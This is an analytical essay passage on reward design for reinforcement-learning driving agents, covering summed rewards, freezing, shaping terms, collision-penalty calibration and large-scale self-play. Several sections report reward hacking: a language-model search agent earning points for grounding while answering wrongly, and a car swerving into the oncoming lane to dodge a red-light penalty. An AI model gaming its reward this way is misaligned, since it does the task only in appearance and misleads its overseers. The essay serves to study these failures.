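The results are Driving Scores, the main metric of CARLA's benchmarks. A Driving Score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. For example, if the factor for running a red light is 0.7, a car that finishes its route but runs two red lights scores 49.

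| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simpler reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the five training runs. The summed reward did better with small mini-batches, which helps explain its popularity. It failed almost completely with larger ones, while the simpler reward improved by 17 points.

On many routes, the policies trained with Roach's reward and the larger mini-batches did not drive at all. Jaeger and colleagues' account is that a stationary car already does well on position and heading and falls short only on speed. Roach's formulas show how this could trap a beginner. A car standing straight in its lane on a clear road scores 0. A beginner moving at 2 m/s, one metre off centre, pointing 0.3 radians (17 degrees) off course and jerking the wheel scores

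0.33 − 0.50 − 0.30 − 0.10 = −0.57

at every step, and loses at least another point when it leaves the route or hits something. Each term penalises a real fault, but a beginner with all of these faults scores higher by stopping.

This account is still a hypothesis, especially about why mini-batch size matters. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more driving smooths the learning process and makes it more prone to local optima. Presumably a noisier update can sometimes move a policy out of a local optimum. The experiment shows the collapse but does not isolate this cause.

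Alternatively, the failed policies may have had too little training. To enlarge the mini-batches, the researchers collected four times as much driving before each round of updates and kept the number of updates per round the same. If the total amount of driving was also the same, as their settings suggest, the policies with larger mini-batches received a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the failed policies had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, so they might have succeeded with a longer run. However, policies trained with the simpler reward improved under the same conditions, so this explanation requires a shortage of updates to hurt training with one reward much more than with the other.

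Exploration may also have played a part. Zhang and colleagues had already encountered the same problem when they developed Roach. A standard version of PPO settled on standing still, but it learned to drive once they added a training signal that encouraged exploration. They did not change the reward, which suggests that the problem came from an interaction in training. Jaeger and colleagues' settings left out the exploration signal. Policies trained with mini-batches of 256 learned to drive without it, but it is not known whether it would have helped those trained with 1,024.

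### Freezing under a collision penalty

An agent trained on a summed reward can stall in this way even without lane-keeping terms. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained agents in self-play, where one learning policy controls all the moving vehicles in a scene. Their reward has three terms: 1 point for reaching a goal, −0.75 for each collision and −0.75 for each time the car leaves the road. A drive continues after a collision, so an agent can be penalised several times in one drive.

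They warn that this set-up can make agents freeze, an example of what Knox and colleagues call a conservative local optimum. An agent that drives at random is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal. PPO evaluates each action against an estimate of the expected return, which can become too low when nearly every outcome is negative. Actions that tend to lead to penalties, such as accelerating, then become rarer, until the agent stays safely on the road and stops heading for its goal.

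For example, suppose a random drive brings two penalties on average and reaches the goal once in a hundred attempts. Its expected score, ignoring discounting, is −1.49, while standing still scores 0. A competent driver would score close to 1.

Cornelisse and colleagues describe freezing as a risk but do not measure how often it happens. They suggest making the policy explore more. Another remedy is to remove an agent when it crashes, without a penalty. Early failures then score 0 instead of a negative number, so a lucky arrival at the goal stands out more. Their own policy, trained on a sum of three reward terms, did well. In 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training, an average of 99.81 per cent of agents per scene reached their goals and 0.44 per cent collided.

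Some of the remaining collisions are more troubling than freezing. Each scene lasts only 9 seconds, and in the worst scenes the researchers found that agents with distant goals tried to squeeze past other vehicles and through narrow lanes, which led to more collisions. The reward weights may help explain this, because an agent that holds back and runs out of time scores 0, while an agent that hits one car and then reaches its goal scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Even with the discount factor of 0.99, hitting the car scores higher than holding back if the agent reaches its goal within 2.8 seconds of the collision.

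The same collision penalty can therefore be large enough to keep a beginner from moving and too small to stop a skilled driver from forcing its way through. This supports Jaeger and colleagues' complaint about delicate tuning. It is also a case where the highest-return drive can include a crash, although someone who blames the weights would say the penalty of 0.75 was too low.

### A language-model agent with a five-term reward

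Summed rewards have caused similar trouble outside driving. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a language model to answer questions by searching. The main reward term measured how closely the answer matched the correct one. A second term rewarded the model for drawing its answer from the passages it had found. Three penalties discouraged excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed search requests. The total was a weighted sum, so the model could give a wrong answer and still score well on every other term.

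After 500 training steps, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8 per cent of questions it had not trained on. By step 1,000 this had fallen to about 19.9 per cent, although the training score had risen to around 0.50 and the grounding score stood at about 88 per cent. At step 1,302 the agent's output degenerated completely. Verma suspected that a length limit was cutting answers short and doubled the limit, but the output collapsed again at step 1,416.

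Verma concludes that adding the terms caused the problem, because whatever the weights, there would still be some way to earn points for good behaviour without a correct answer. That may be too strong, since a heavy enough weight on correctness could make those points not worth pursuing. He addressed the problem by multiplying the behavioural terms by a measure of correctness, so that a completely wrong answer earned nothing from them.

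In Verma's other experiments, however, an agent rewarded for correctness alone also failed. It flooded the search tool with requests and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. In the same comparisons, an agent trained on the plain sum kept working, though less well than one trained on the multiplied terms. Verma thinks the sum kept working because several different terms still give the agent something to learn from when one of them stops providing useful feedback. Adding terms thus seems to have given the agent a shortcut but also made training less likely to collapse.

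The exact size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. Verma warns that his early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, so a score near 50 per cent can be off by 16 percentage points in either direction.

### How much of the blame belongs to the sum

Most of the driving failures above leave a car useless rather than dangerous, unless it stops where other drivers expect it to keep moving. Too much caution can also make a car break traffic rules. Zhang and colleagues found that CARLA's rule-based autopilot often waited so long at junctions that it missed the green light and then ran the red. In one test it ran red lights 1.93 times per kilometre, compared with 0.16 for Roach. The autopilot has no learned reward, so this shows only that timid driving can be unsafe.

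Some of Roach's failures are dangerous, but it is not clear that adding the reward terms together causes them. Roach tends to collide after right turns, and Zhang and colleagues trace this to the rules that set the desired speed. The obstacle detector covers only a sector of about 40 degrees ahead and misses vehicles and pedestrians to the right, so the speed term can reward driving on when the car should slow down. The speed term is itself faulty and would have the same blind spot if it were the whole reward.

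Lane changes initially seem a better example of a dangerous sum. A route-planning algorithm fixes in advance where Roach should change lanes. If another vehicle is in the way, the car must either stop and wait, which is dangerous on a highway, or move over anyway. Jaeger and colleagues report that Roach frequently failed to stop and crashed. The position term strongly favours moving over, because a car 3.5 metres from its planned lane loses 1.75 points per step, more than the speed term can provide.

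But Jaeger and colleagues saw the same kind of crash under a reward that let the car choose its own lane. The policy still followed the planned route drawn on its map. When they drew the route only inside junctions, these crashes became less common, so the information the policy received was at least part of the cause.

The clearest evidence against the view that addition itself creates the danger also comes from *CaRL*. Jaeger and colleagues trained a version of their policy for nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings of real traffic, and added terms for time to collision, speed limits and comfort to the progress reward. The policy's overall score in replayed traffic rose from 91.3 to 93.9 out of 100, although it also trained for twice as many steps. Its comfort score rose from 89 to 97, and its collision-avoidance score barely changed, from 97.4 to 97.2.

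The researchers do not recommend this reward in general, because it did worse in their early CARLA experiments, where policies got stuck not driving. In nuPlan, the car starts at the speed of the recorded human driver, so even a policy early in training cannot avoid driving. If the car stops, the replayed traffic may run into it.

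## The view that the terms and weights are at fault, not the addition

Knox and colleagues accept that reward terms are added together and look for faults in the terms and their weights. Their paper, first released in 2021 and published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, distinguishes between the outcomes people want from a drive and the ways of driving that usually lead to them. If every term measures a wanted outcome and has the right weight, a policy that gives up a little of one outcome for more of another is making a good trade-off. When a summed reward leads to harm, the designer should therefore look for a shaping term that rewards a way of driving rather than an outcome, a wrong weight, or an outcome that is left out or counted twice.

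### Fuel against collisions

Knox and colleagues use the example of a reward that includes fuel cost and collisions. They argue that a correctly weighted fuel term would hardly change how often the car crashes. The term seems to make the car less safe because it discourages acceleration, which is sometimes needed to avoid a collision, but they answer that avoiding a collision is worth far more than the fuel.

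They suggest expressing every outcome in money, though they do not put numbers on this example. Government agencies price small reductions in the risk of death with the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a burst of acceleration burns 5 cents of fuel. At that price, the fuel term would stop the car from accelerating only if doing so cut the chance of a death by less than about one in 230 million. A designer who picks round numbers instead might subtract 10 points for a collision and 0.05 for the burst of acceleration. The car then accelerates only if doing so cuts the chance of a collision by more than half a percentage point. Both reward functions add the same two terms, but only the second makes the car dangerous. On this view, the car in the earlier example would not brake for a hazard because its comfort weight is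 too high.

With shaping terms, by contrast, a car can give up some safety to stay in the middle of its lane and gain nothing people want in return. Unless the shaping is potential-based, training can therefore raise the score on the shaping term while making the drive worse overall. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

A missing term can also do harm. A car rewarded for progress but not for its passengers' experience may accelerate and brake violently. Counting an outcome twice is harder to spot. Suppose a designer penalises both collisions and the owner's repair bills. Damage to the car now counts under both terms, and if the collision penalty is a fixed amount, hitting a wall can lose the car more points than hitting a pedestrian, who does less damage to the bodywork. Deleting either term would leave a gap, because only the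 collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair term covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, then dropping the repairs part.

### Nineteen published rewards

To see how common these faults were, they reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Thirteen clearly used shaping terms, and two more arguably did. The terms rewarded cars for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for changing lanes, for not steering straight, and in one case for having the turn signal on.

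They studied ten of the papers closely, usually by writing to the authors for missing details. Eight of the ten used shaping terms, and none of the eight kept them separate from the rest of the reward. Only one discussed the drawbacks of shaping. Its cars in a racing game stuck to the middle of the track when a faster line was available. Three of the eight reported the return their policies achieved. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a car that often crashed was following its reward or had not finished learning.

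The survey's best-known test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine rewards for which returns could be calculated, seven gave the crash a higher return. The table shows four of the nine, which come from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, from Toromanoff and colleagues, from Wang and colleagues (2020), who combined learning with a motion planner, and from Isele and colleagues (2018), who trained a car to cross junctions.

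| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gave 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, subtracted 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecked the car. Wang and colleagues' reward subtracted 50 points for a collision, but a parked car lost more than that every four seconds for not moving at the desired speed.

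In all nine rewards, safe arrival scores highest of the three drives, so the test does not show that the best policy crashes. It shows which failure scores higher under each reward when the car cannot arrive safely, as a half-trained car often cannot. It also shows how little some designers penalised a crash beyond the loss of the reward for the rest of the trip. That loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. Under the CARLA reward, a crash forfeits about 500 points at the halfway mark and about 10 with 10 metres left.

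The two rewards that passed the test both penalise time and give no reward for distance or speed, so a car that crashes halfway has earned nothing to offset the collision penalty. They are also the only two of the ten without shaping terms, which seems to support Knox and colleagues' view, but the lack of a reward for progress is a simpler explanation. Progress is an outcome people want, and in most of the seven failures the fault was a progress or speed term that was too large relative to the collision penalty.

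### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank outcomes in the right order and still encourage far too much risk. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a reward worth 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that crashes once in every ten trips and arrives on the other nine averages 4 points per trip, so it scores higher than a car that stays parked.

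To measure this, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If G stands for the return of each drive, then

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

and so

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(crash)]

For Isele and colleagues' reward this gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

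or about five safe arrivals for every crash. The route across the junction is only about 20 metres long, and a car that crashes covers half of it, so the reward approves of a car that crashes every 0.11 kilometres.

The parked car's return of −1 comes from the time limit, which few designers would think of as a safety setting. The car loses 0.01 points at each of 100 steps before the attempt ends after 20 seconds. In the scenarios where something blocked the car's view, the limit was 60 seconds, so a parked car would lose 3 points. If the other returns stayed the same, the car would then need fewer than two safe arrivals per crash to score better on average than by staying parked.

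The most cautious of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, breaks even at about 1 kilometre per collision. (This figure fits the reward's formula but not the crash return printed in the appendix.) Knox and colleagues compared the nine figures with estimates for American drivers, including a rough one for 16- and 17-year-olds over the legal alcohol limit. None of the rewards required safer driving than that of the drunk teenagers. Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as they do and still break even.

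The comparison is rough. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, and several others were for short, difficult manoeuvres, while the human figures cover all kinds of road and count only collisions reported to the police. The calculation also ignores discounting. But a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. To match the drunk teenager, Isele and colleagues would have needed a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 points instead of 10. They would also have had to phase it in, or an untrained agent would very likely learn never to move.

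### Tuning by trial and error

All eight author teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had written down a weighted sum, trained a car with it, looked at how the car drove, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues worry that a reward tuned this way fits the conditions of the tuning, including the learning algorithm and the length of the trial runs, and may produce different driving under other conditions. They suspect that designers usually change those conditions by training for longer once they have settled on a reward. They accept tuning a shaping term that the designer keeps separate, and tuning when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

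Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested this worry in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

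They trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the same order. Training with one reward produced about 94,000 steps without hunger at 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. The collapse of Roach's driving reward with larger mini-batches may be another example of a reward's results depending on the training settings.

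Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, an hour to design a reward for this task. Every available learning algorithm could learn the task from the plain reward of 1 point for each step without hunger, yet 97 per cent of participants added shaping. Some 53 per cent submitted rewards whose best policy failed the task when food and water were far apart. Of 22 people who had tried more than one reward and whose rewards were sound at least in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they chose with at least one standard algorithm.

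One participant gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. Thirst scored lower than hunger because it seemed worse. Under this sensible-sounding ranking, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 points at every step. If the agent sets off for food nine steps away, it has only about a 39 per cent chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty. If it becomes thirsty first, it loses a point at every step on the way back.

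Although each number looks reasonable and the trouble appears only when they accumulate over time, this example supports Knox and colleagues' view more than the view that addition is at fault. The plain reward also assigns four numbers and adds them up, and its best policy does the task, so the participant needed different numbers. Most of the other participants reasoned in the same way. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent talked about how good each situation was, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards would build up.

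A road offers many more ways than the toy grid for a reward to work in one place and fail in another. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) searched for driving scenes that would expose faults in a designer's reward. The simulated car crashed in one scene that a standard measure of difficulty would have rated as easy, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A designer who tuned the reward only on busy roads could have missed the fault.

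### Rewards from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey on recent rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that Knox and colleagues' checks were the only real framework for validating a driving reward, and that some of the checks were impractical to do by hand. Part of the work can be automated. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, also from 2024, describes a method that verifies a reward together with a model of the vehicle before training and gives the designer counterexamples where the reward goes wrong.

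The indifference calculation, applied to individual papers, suggests that low collision penalties are still common. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If its other terms are ignored and a parked car scores zero, two arrivals offset five collisions with vehicles, and three offset five with pedestrians or cyclists. The self-play reward of Cornelisse and colleagues correctly scores a parked car above one that crashes and never arrives, but three arrivals are enough to offset four such crashes.

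*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeats Knox and colleagues' advice about measuring outcomes, but notes that shaping still works in practice and that designers will keep using it until there is a better method. It also warns that adding a lane-centring reward to existing safety terms can leave a car stuck behind slower traffic. Knox and colleagues would blame the centring term, but the survey describes a local optimum that arises from the combination.

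*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) double-counts by using two separate penalties for changes in longitudinal acceleration and another for jerk, which measures much the same thing. The overlap may be deliberate, since the system learns several driving styles. The list of weights also includes a shaping term, 2.75 points for braking when there is an obstacle ahead.

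These are single papers, so they don't show how widespread the faults are. A reward that fails a check may also produce a car that drives well. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its agent learned safe policies even with the collision penalty set to zero, as long as a crash ended all further reward, because losing that reward acted as a penalty. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) draw the collision weight for their simulated drivers at random between 0 and 1, so some drivers lose almost nothing by crashing. This is part of the training design, though it would be a fault in a reward for a car on the road.

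Some designers have moved away from a plain sum without removing the problem. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for comfort, speed and lane position. If the car crashes, −5 replaces its entire return for that 3.2-second stretch, but it keeps the points from earlier stretches. If the progress measure can reach 1 at each step, one stretch is worth up to 27.5 points, so a car could drive well for a few seconds, crash, and still score more than a parked one.

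### Whether "correctly weighted" assumes the answer

The argument depends heavily on the words "correctly weighted". If the correct weights are defined as those under which every trade-off leaves people better off, then any harm proves that a weight was wrong, and no driving experiment could count against the view.

A weight matters only relative to the other terms, so a wrong weight is always a fault in how the terms combine. Abouelazm and colleagues blame the sum and Knox and colleagues blame the weight, but they may be describing the same failure.

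The view is testable if the designer can set the weights without looking at how the trained car drives. Knox recommends listing the outcomes that matter, starting with a plain weighted sum, and adjusting the weights until the reward ranks gambles over outcomes as people do. For example, people might say how many cancelled trips they would accept to avoid one minor collision. If a car learned the best policy for the resulting reward and still drove dangerously, that would be evidence against the view. The test depends on people reporting their preferences accurately. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward matches someone's preferences, and warns that the measure becomes unreliable if the stated preferences are not what the person really believes.

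Designers seldom choose weights this way. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) gives its safe-distance term two-thirds of the weight among the running terms because safety is the priority. The weight reflects that priority but doesn't specify how much collision risk the car should accept to save a second. Training may also change the effect of a well-chosen weight. Knox points out that some algorithms clip large rewards, so a designer who sets a collision at −1,000,000 and an arrival at 1 may end up training the agent on values of equal size.

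A given set of terms may also have no correct weights. Knox and colleagues describe two ride services. One always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A term for the proportion of the route covered averages 0.5 for both, so no weight on that term can favour the second service, which most people would prefer. Knox and colleagues also concede that a weighted sum may be the wrong form altogether, for instance if success means both arriving and not crashing, with no credit for either alone. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, note that some tasks are known to be impossible to express with any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A defender can fairly reply that the ride services only need a better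 progress term, but this changes the claim from "the weights were wrong" to "some other reward would have worked", which is much harder to dispute.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, reliable in the situations the designer had in mind and doubtful elsewhere. For example, weights that suit a dry motorway may be wrong for a school street.

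### What tuning hides

Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the 19 publications. They suggest that tuning may explain this, since a designer who saw a car behave disastrously would have changed the reward before publishing it.

If so, the published record is poor evidence of how often sensible terms combine badly, because its rewards are the ones left after designers discarded those that visibly failed, and how many they discarded is unknown. The record is equally poor evidence for Knox and colleagues' own view. They recommend a sum of wanted outcomes at weights people would endorse, but almost nobody had tried this. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and all nine rewards that allowed the calculation had weights far too lenient about collisions. The survey shows that faulty terms and weights were common, but it cannot show that a reward without them would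 be safe.

Tuning also removes only faults the designer can see. Language models can now do the tuning by writing a reward, training an agent with it and revising the reward based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such systems on simulated robots and notes that later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients of a weighted sum. In one task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The score used to judge success did not reveal this. Tuning a driving reward on average scores could likewise leave a rare but serious danger in place.

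It would help if more papers described the rewards that researchers tried and abandoned, as a few do. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier version of its reward gave the car credit for every second it kept moving. The car learned to avoid collisions but drove more conservatively than the researchers wanted, so they replaced the term with a reward for high speed.

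## The view that a plain sum works if training is broad enough

One of the most successful driving policies of recent years learned from a reward that Knox and colleagues would criticise. The reward mixes outcomes with shaping terms, and even at its most cautious setting, a car that reached four goals for every crash at 5 m/s would score higher than a parked one. Yet *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation. Their system, Gigaflow, trained it on 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years, of driving. They argue that training on this scale largely makes up for a simple simulated world and a simple reward. If they are right, a plain sum of ordinary reward terms leads to unsafe behaviour mainly when the policy has trained too little, or in too narrow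 a range of traffic.

### How self-play works

Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once, and all the moving road users in them share one neural network. Training repeats five steps.

1. The simulator places up to 150 road users at random on a map, from pedestrians to large vehicles. Each gets a destination and up to three waypoints to pass on the way.
2. Every 0.3 seconds, each road user observes its own speed and position, the nearby road, and up to 20 other road users. It cannot see where the others are going.
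3. The network chooses an action for each road user separately.
4. The simulator moves them all and works out a separate reward for each.
5. The learning algorithm, PPO, updates the network using their pooled experience, after discarding the roughly 80 per cent of moments that would hardly change it.

Every update improves the surrounding traffic as well as the car, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing new exercises. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the far lane still could not merge reliably, and after 100 billion, every car got through without incident. If the combined reward terms only slow learning or trap it for a while, more practice like this may be enough.

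Agents trained only with copies of themselves may learn to rely on one another's habits. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore had up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to detect other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. They also gave the agents different rewards.

### One network, many sets of weights

In reward conditioning, the policy receives its reward weights as an input. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, keeping the ordinary weighted sum but giving every agent its own weights. The simulator draws these at random at the start of a drive and shows them only to that agent. In Gigaflow, one car may lose almost no reward for a low-speed collision while the car beside it loses 3 points. The network learns to drive well with either set of weights and to allow for the possibility that the car in the next lane is reckless.

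Because the weights are an input, designers can change them after training to adjust the driving style. They still have to decide how much a collision should count against a late arrival. Random weights may also help prevent the freezing described earlier, since agents with low collision weights gain little by standing still and the shared network learns from their attempts to move.

The terms still affect one another. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried 200 random sets of weights in recorded traffic scenes. With a low comfort penalty, the policy took turns more aggressively to stay in its lane and keep its centring reward. With a high centring weight, it stayed in its lane even when changing lanes would have let it progress faster.

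### Three million kilometres between incidents

For their long-distance test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the reward weights to favour cautious driving and counted every collision and every time a car left the road. The average car drove for 17.5 years between incidents. They compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco.

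The comparison favours Gigaflow in several ways. All 50 drivers in each simulated world used the same cautious policy, so the test measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself. The test also left out the random disturbances to the cars' handling and made each car perceive itself as 10 centimetres larger on every side. The cars averaged only about 20 km/h, judging by the distance and time.

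Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on standard benchmarks with other kinds of traffic. It had not trained on any of these benchmarks, though its training maps were based on CARLA's. It achieved Driving Scores of 92 to 99 on three sets of CARLA routes. The researchers also reviewed every collision in two benchmarks built from recordings of real traffic, and published the videos.

| Benchmark | Collisions | Causes, according to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues |
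|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 15 in 1,118 scenes | 9 from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, 4 from pedestrians who did not react to the car, 2 from other vehicles running red lights |
| Waymax | 187 in 44,097 scenes | 55.6% from the behaviour of simulated traffic, 41.7% from scenes that began with a collision, 2.7% (five scenes) avoidable and the policy's fault |

By this count, the policy was to blame for five collisions in more than 45,000 scenes. Under nuPlan's automatic rule for assigning fault, which is stricter, the policy scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, where 100 means it caused none.

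In CARLA, pedestrians or cyclists darting into the road caused 20 per cent of the infractions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that preventing those collisions would require drastic overfitting to that type of scene. That may be right, but a careful human driver slows down beside a busy pavement, and a car that is already going slowly can avoid more of these collisions.

The benchmarks also measure different things. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not score red-light violations.

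### How a lenient reward can produce a careful driver

Gigaflow's weights create the same conflict as in the earlier example of a car that would not brake for a hazard. With the comfort weight used in the long-distance test and the training step length, the car loses at least 0.15 points for a second of hard braking. It loses 4 points for a collision at 10 m/s. If it loses nothing else in a crash, a second of hard braking improves its expected score only when it lowers the chance of such a collision by at least about 4 percentage points.

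A skilled driver seldom has to choose between a harsh stop and a risk of collision. The comfort penalty applies only above a certain acceleration or jerk, so a car that notices a hazard early can brake gently enough to avoid the penalty. The car also rarely has to risk a crash to reach its goal. With enough practice, a policy can learn to do well on every term at once, and the exact weights then matter much less. This may be why Gigaflow drives so much more safely than its reward requires. The argument is weaker for hazards that appear without warning, because the car then has to make that choice.

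Gigaflow's result also weakens the case against large-scale training on a summed reward. When Jaeger and colleagues raised their mini-batches from 256 to 1,024 steps of driving, a policy trained on Roach's summed reward almost stopped working. Gigaflow's training succeeded with batches of 256,000 and its own summed reward. It also used a signal that encourages exploration, which Jaeger and colleagues left out, so either that signal or the different reward terms could explain the contrast.

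### Why Gigaflow's red lights were short

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues deliberately limited variety in one respect by keeping every red light in training to 10 seconds or less. The agents discount later rewards, so a long red light would have made running it more rewarding than waiting.

With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a 10-second wait reduces the value of all later rewards by about 3 per cent, and a 60-second wait reduces it by about 18 per cent. If the rest of the drive is worth 4 points, the car loses 0.13 points by waiting 10 seconds at a red light and 0.73 by waiting 60. With a penalty of 0.5 points for crossing on red, the car therefore scores higher by waiting at the short light but by running the long one. Even at the maximum penalty of 1 point, running the light scores higher once the wait exceeds about 86 seconds.

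In the benchmarks, the policy waited at lights that stayed red for much longer than those in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the policy being reactive: it responds to what it currently observes, and it had learned to stop at red. It may be safe at long red lights partly because it never trained on them. Including them would have made the training broader, but could have taught agents with modest red-light weights to drive through. The interaction between reward terms is in the objective, and the designers avoided it by restricting the training conditions.

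### A similar system for Tartu

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, built a similar system, aiming eventually to drive a real car in their city. They trained it on a detailed map of Tartu with 32 agents in each small area, plus up to 48 stationary vehicles and pedestrians on fixed paths. The table compares the main terms of their reward with Gigaflow's. Where it gives a range, each agent drew its own weight from that range.

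| What triggers the term | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +1 | +0.25 |
| Collision | 0 to −3, and −0.1 per m/s | 0 to −1, plus 10% per m/s |
| Leaving the road | 0 to −3 | 0 to −1, plus 10% per m/s |
| Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to −1 | 0 to −1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per step | 0 to −0.1 | 0 to −0.01 |
| Driving against the lane at 10 m/s, per second | at most −0.28 | at most −0.25 |
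| Each metre from the lane centre, per second | at most about −0.0075 | at most about −0.025 |
| Moving along the lane, per second | up to +0.0025 | up to +0.0025 |

In CARLA, their two networks achieved Driving Scores of only 17 to 30 on the routes where Gigaflow had scored 92 to 99. Some of the networks' behaviour still supports the idea that good driving can emerge without a specific reward. No term rewards choosing the correct lane, yet in 128 test scenes where a car began in the wrong lane for its next turn, it failed to move over in time only once.

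### Passing round the red light

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of the networks, a Transformer. They estimate that about 84 per cent occurred because CARLA's red-light rule is stricter than the one used in training. The training rule penalised a car if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

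The other 16 per cent, or about 18 violations, were reward hacking. The simulated stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car swerved into the oncoming lane, went round the line and ran the red light without a penalty.

The weights suggest why this could increase the total reward. In the tests, every weight was at its maximum. Waypoints were about 5 seconds apart, so suppose that each second saved is worth 0.05 points, the rate at which a moving car collects waypoint rewards. The true value depends on the discount factor. Suppose also that the light will stay red for 8 seconds and that passing round the line takes 1 second in the oncoming lane.

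| Choice | Red-light term | Lane terms | Value of lost time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Drive across the stop line | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Pass round it | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The red-light term gives the same score for passing round the line as for waiting. Under the waypoint reward, the car collects its next points sooner by moving, so the two terms together favour passing round the line.

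The lane terms should discourage the detour, but their penalties grow with time and the car needs to spend only a moment on the wrong side. The loss is 0.25, as in the table, if the simulator compares the car's direction with that of the oncoming lane, but only about 0.09 if it still uses the original lane. Half of the agents in training also had direction weights no more than a tenth of the maximum, and the network may have learned the manoeuvre from them.

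The collision term makes the detour less attractive when there is oncoming traffic. However, a collision at 10 m/s loses 2 points, so passing round the line still scores higher than waiting if the chance of a crash is below about 7 per cent, ignoring any later rewards the crash would forfeit.

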